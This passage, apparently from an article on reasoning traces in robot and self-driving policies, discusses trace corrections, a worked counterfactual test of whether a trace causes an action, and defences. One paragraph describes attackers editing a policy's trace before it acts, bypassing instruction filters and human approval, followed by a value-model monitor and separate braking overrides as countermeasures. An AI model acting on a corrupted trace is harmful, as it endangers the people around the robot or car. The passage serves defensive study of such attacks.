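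Training a policy to follow its trace more closely should make corrections more effective, and Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of this. They had GPT-5.6 Sol correct their policy's traces during two simulated tasks. On a flower-arranging task, the corrections raised success by 28 points before this agreement training and by 40 points after it. On a task with a chemistry tube, the gains were 18 and 22 points. The same training would presumably make a false correction more harmful, but they didn't test this.

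Trinh and colleagues point out that the same property that lets people repair a robot through its trace also lets attackers corrupt it. An attacker who can edit the trace before the policy chooses its motion needs no access to the robot or its cameras. Common safeguards, such as filtering instructions or asking a person to approve them, don't check the trace.

One response is to catch wrong traces before they reach the action decoder. Karnik and colleagues trained a value model that flagged 86.4% of Alpamayo's incorrect traces and 10.3% of its correct ones. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest limiting how much the text can influence safety-critical decisions. For example, a separate braking system could stop the car for an obstacle whatever the trace contained. The car would be safer, but its trace would no longer explain every stop, so the braking system would need to record when it overrode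 the policy.

### Which claims still need an intervention

A body makes some parts of a trace much easier to check, but the reason for an action isn't one of them.

| Claim in the trace | How to check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The hand is holding the cup | see whether the cup moves with the hand | whether this belief affected the next movement |
| The car will slow down | compare the motor commands and speed with the trace | whether it would have slowed with different text |
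| A pedestrian is ahead | use the camera images or the simulator's record | whether the pedestrian affected the path |
| The car is slowing because of the pedestrian | remove the pedestrian from the images, and separately from the trace | whether another cause would have been enough |

Testing the last claim requires two interventions, because the pedestrian can affect the car through the images, the text or both. A researcher could run all four combinations with the same decoder noise. Suppose the car starts at 10 metres per second and the runs give these planned speeds two seconds later:

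| | Trace: yield to the pedestrian | Trace: the road is clear |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian in the images** | 4 m/s | 5 m/s |
| **Pedestrian removed** | 9 m/s | 10 m/s |

In this example, removing the pedestrian from the images raises the planned speed by 5 metres per second, while changing the trace raises it by only 1. The trace gives the right reason for slowing down, but the car would have slowed almost as much without those words. If the two increases were swapped, the pedestrian would affect the car mainly through the text. A passenger would see the same trace in both cases, and the car would slow to the same speed, but correcting a mistake in the trace could be expected to change the car's behaviour much only in the second case.
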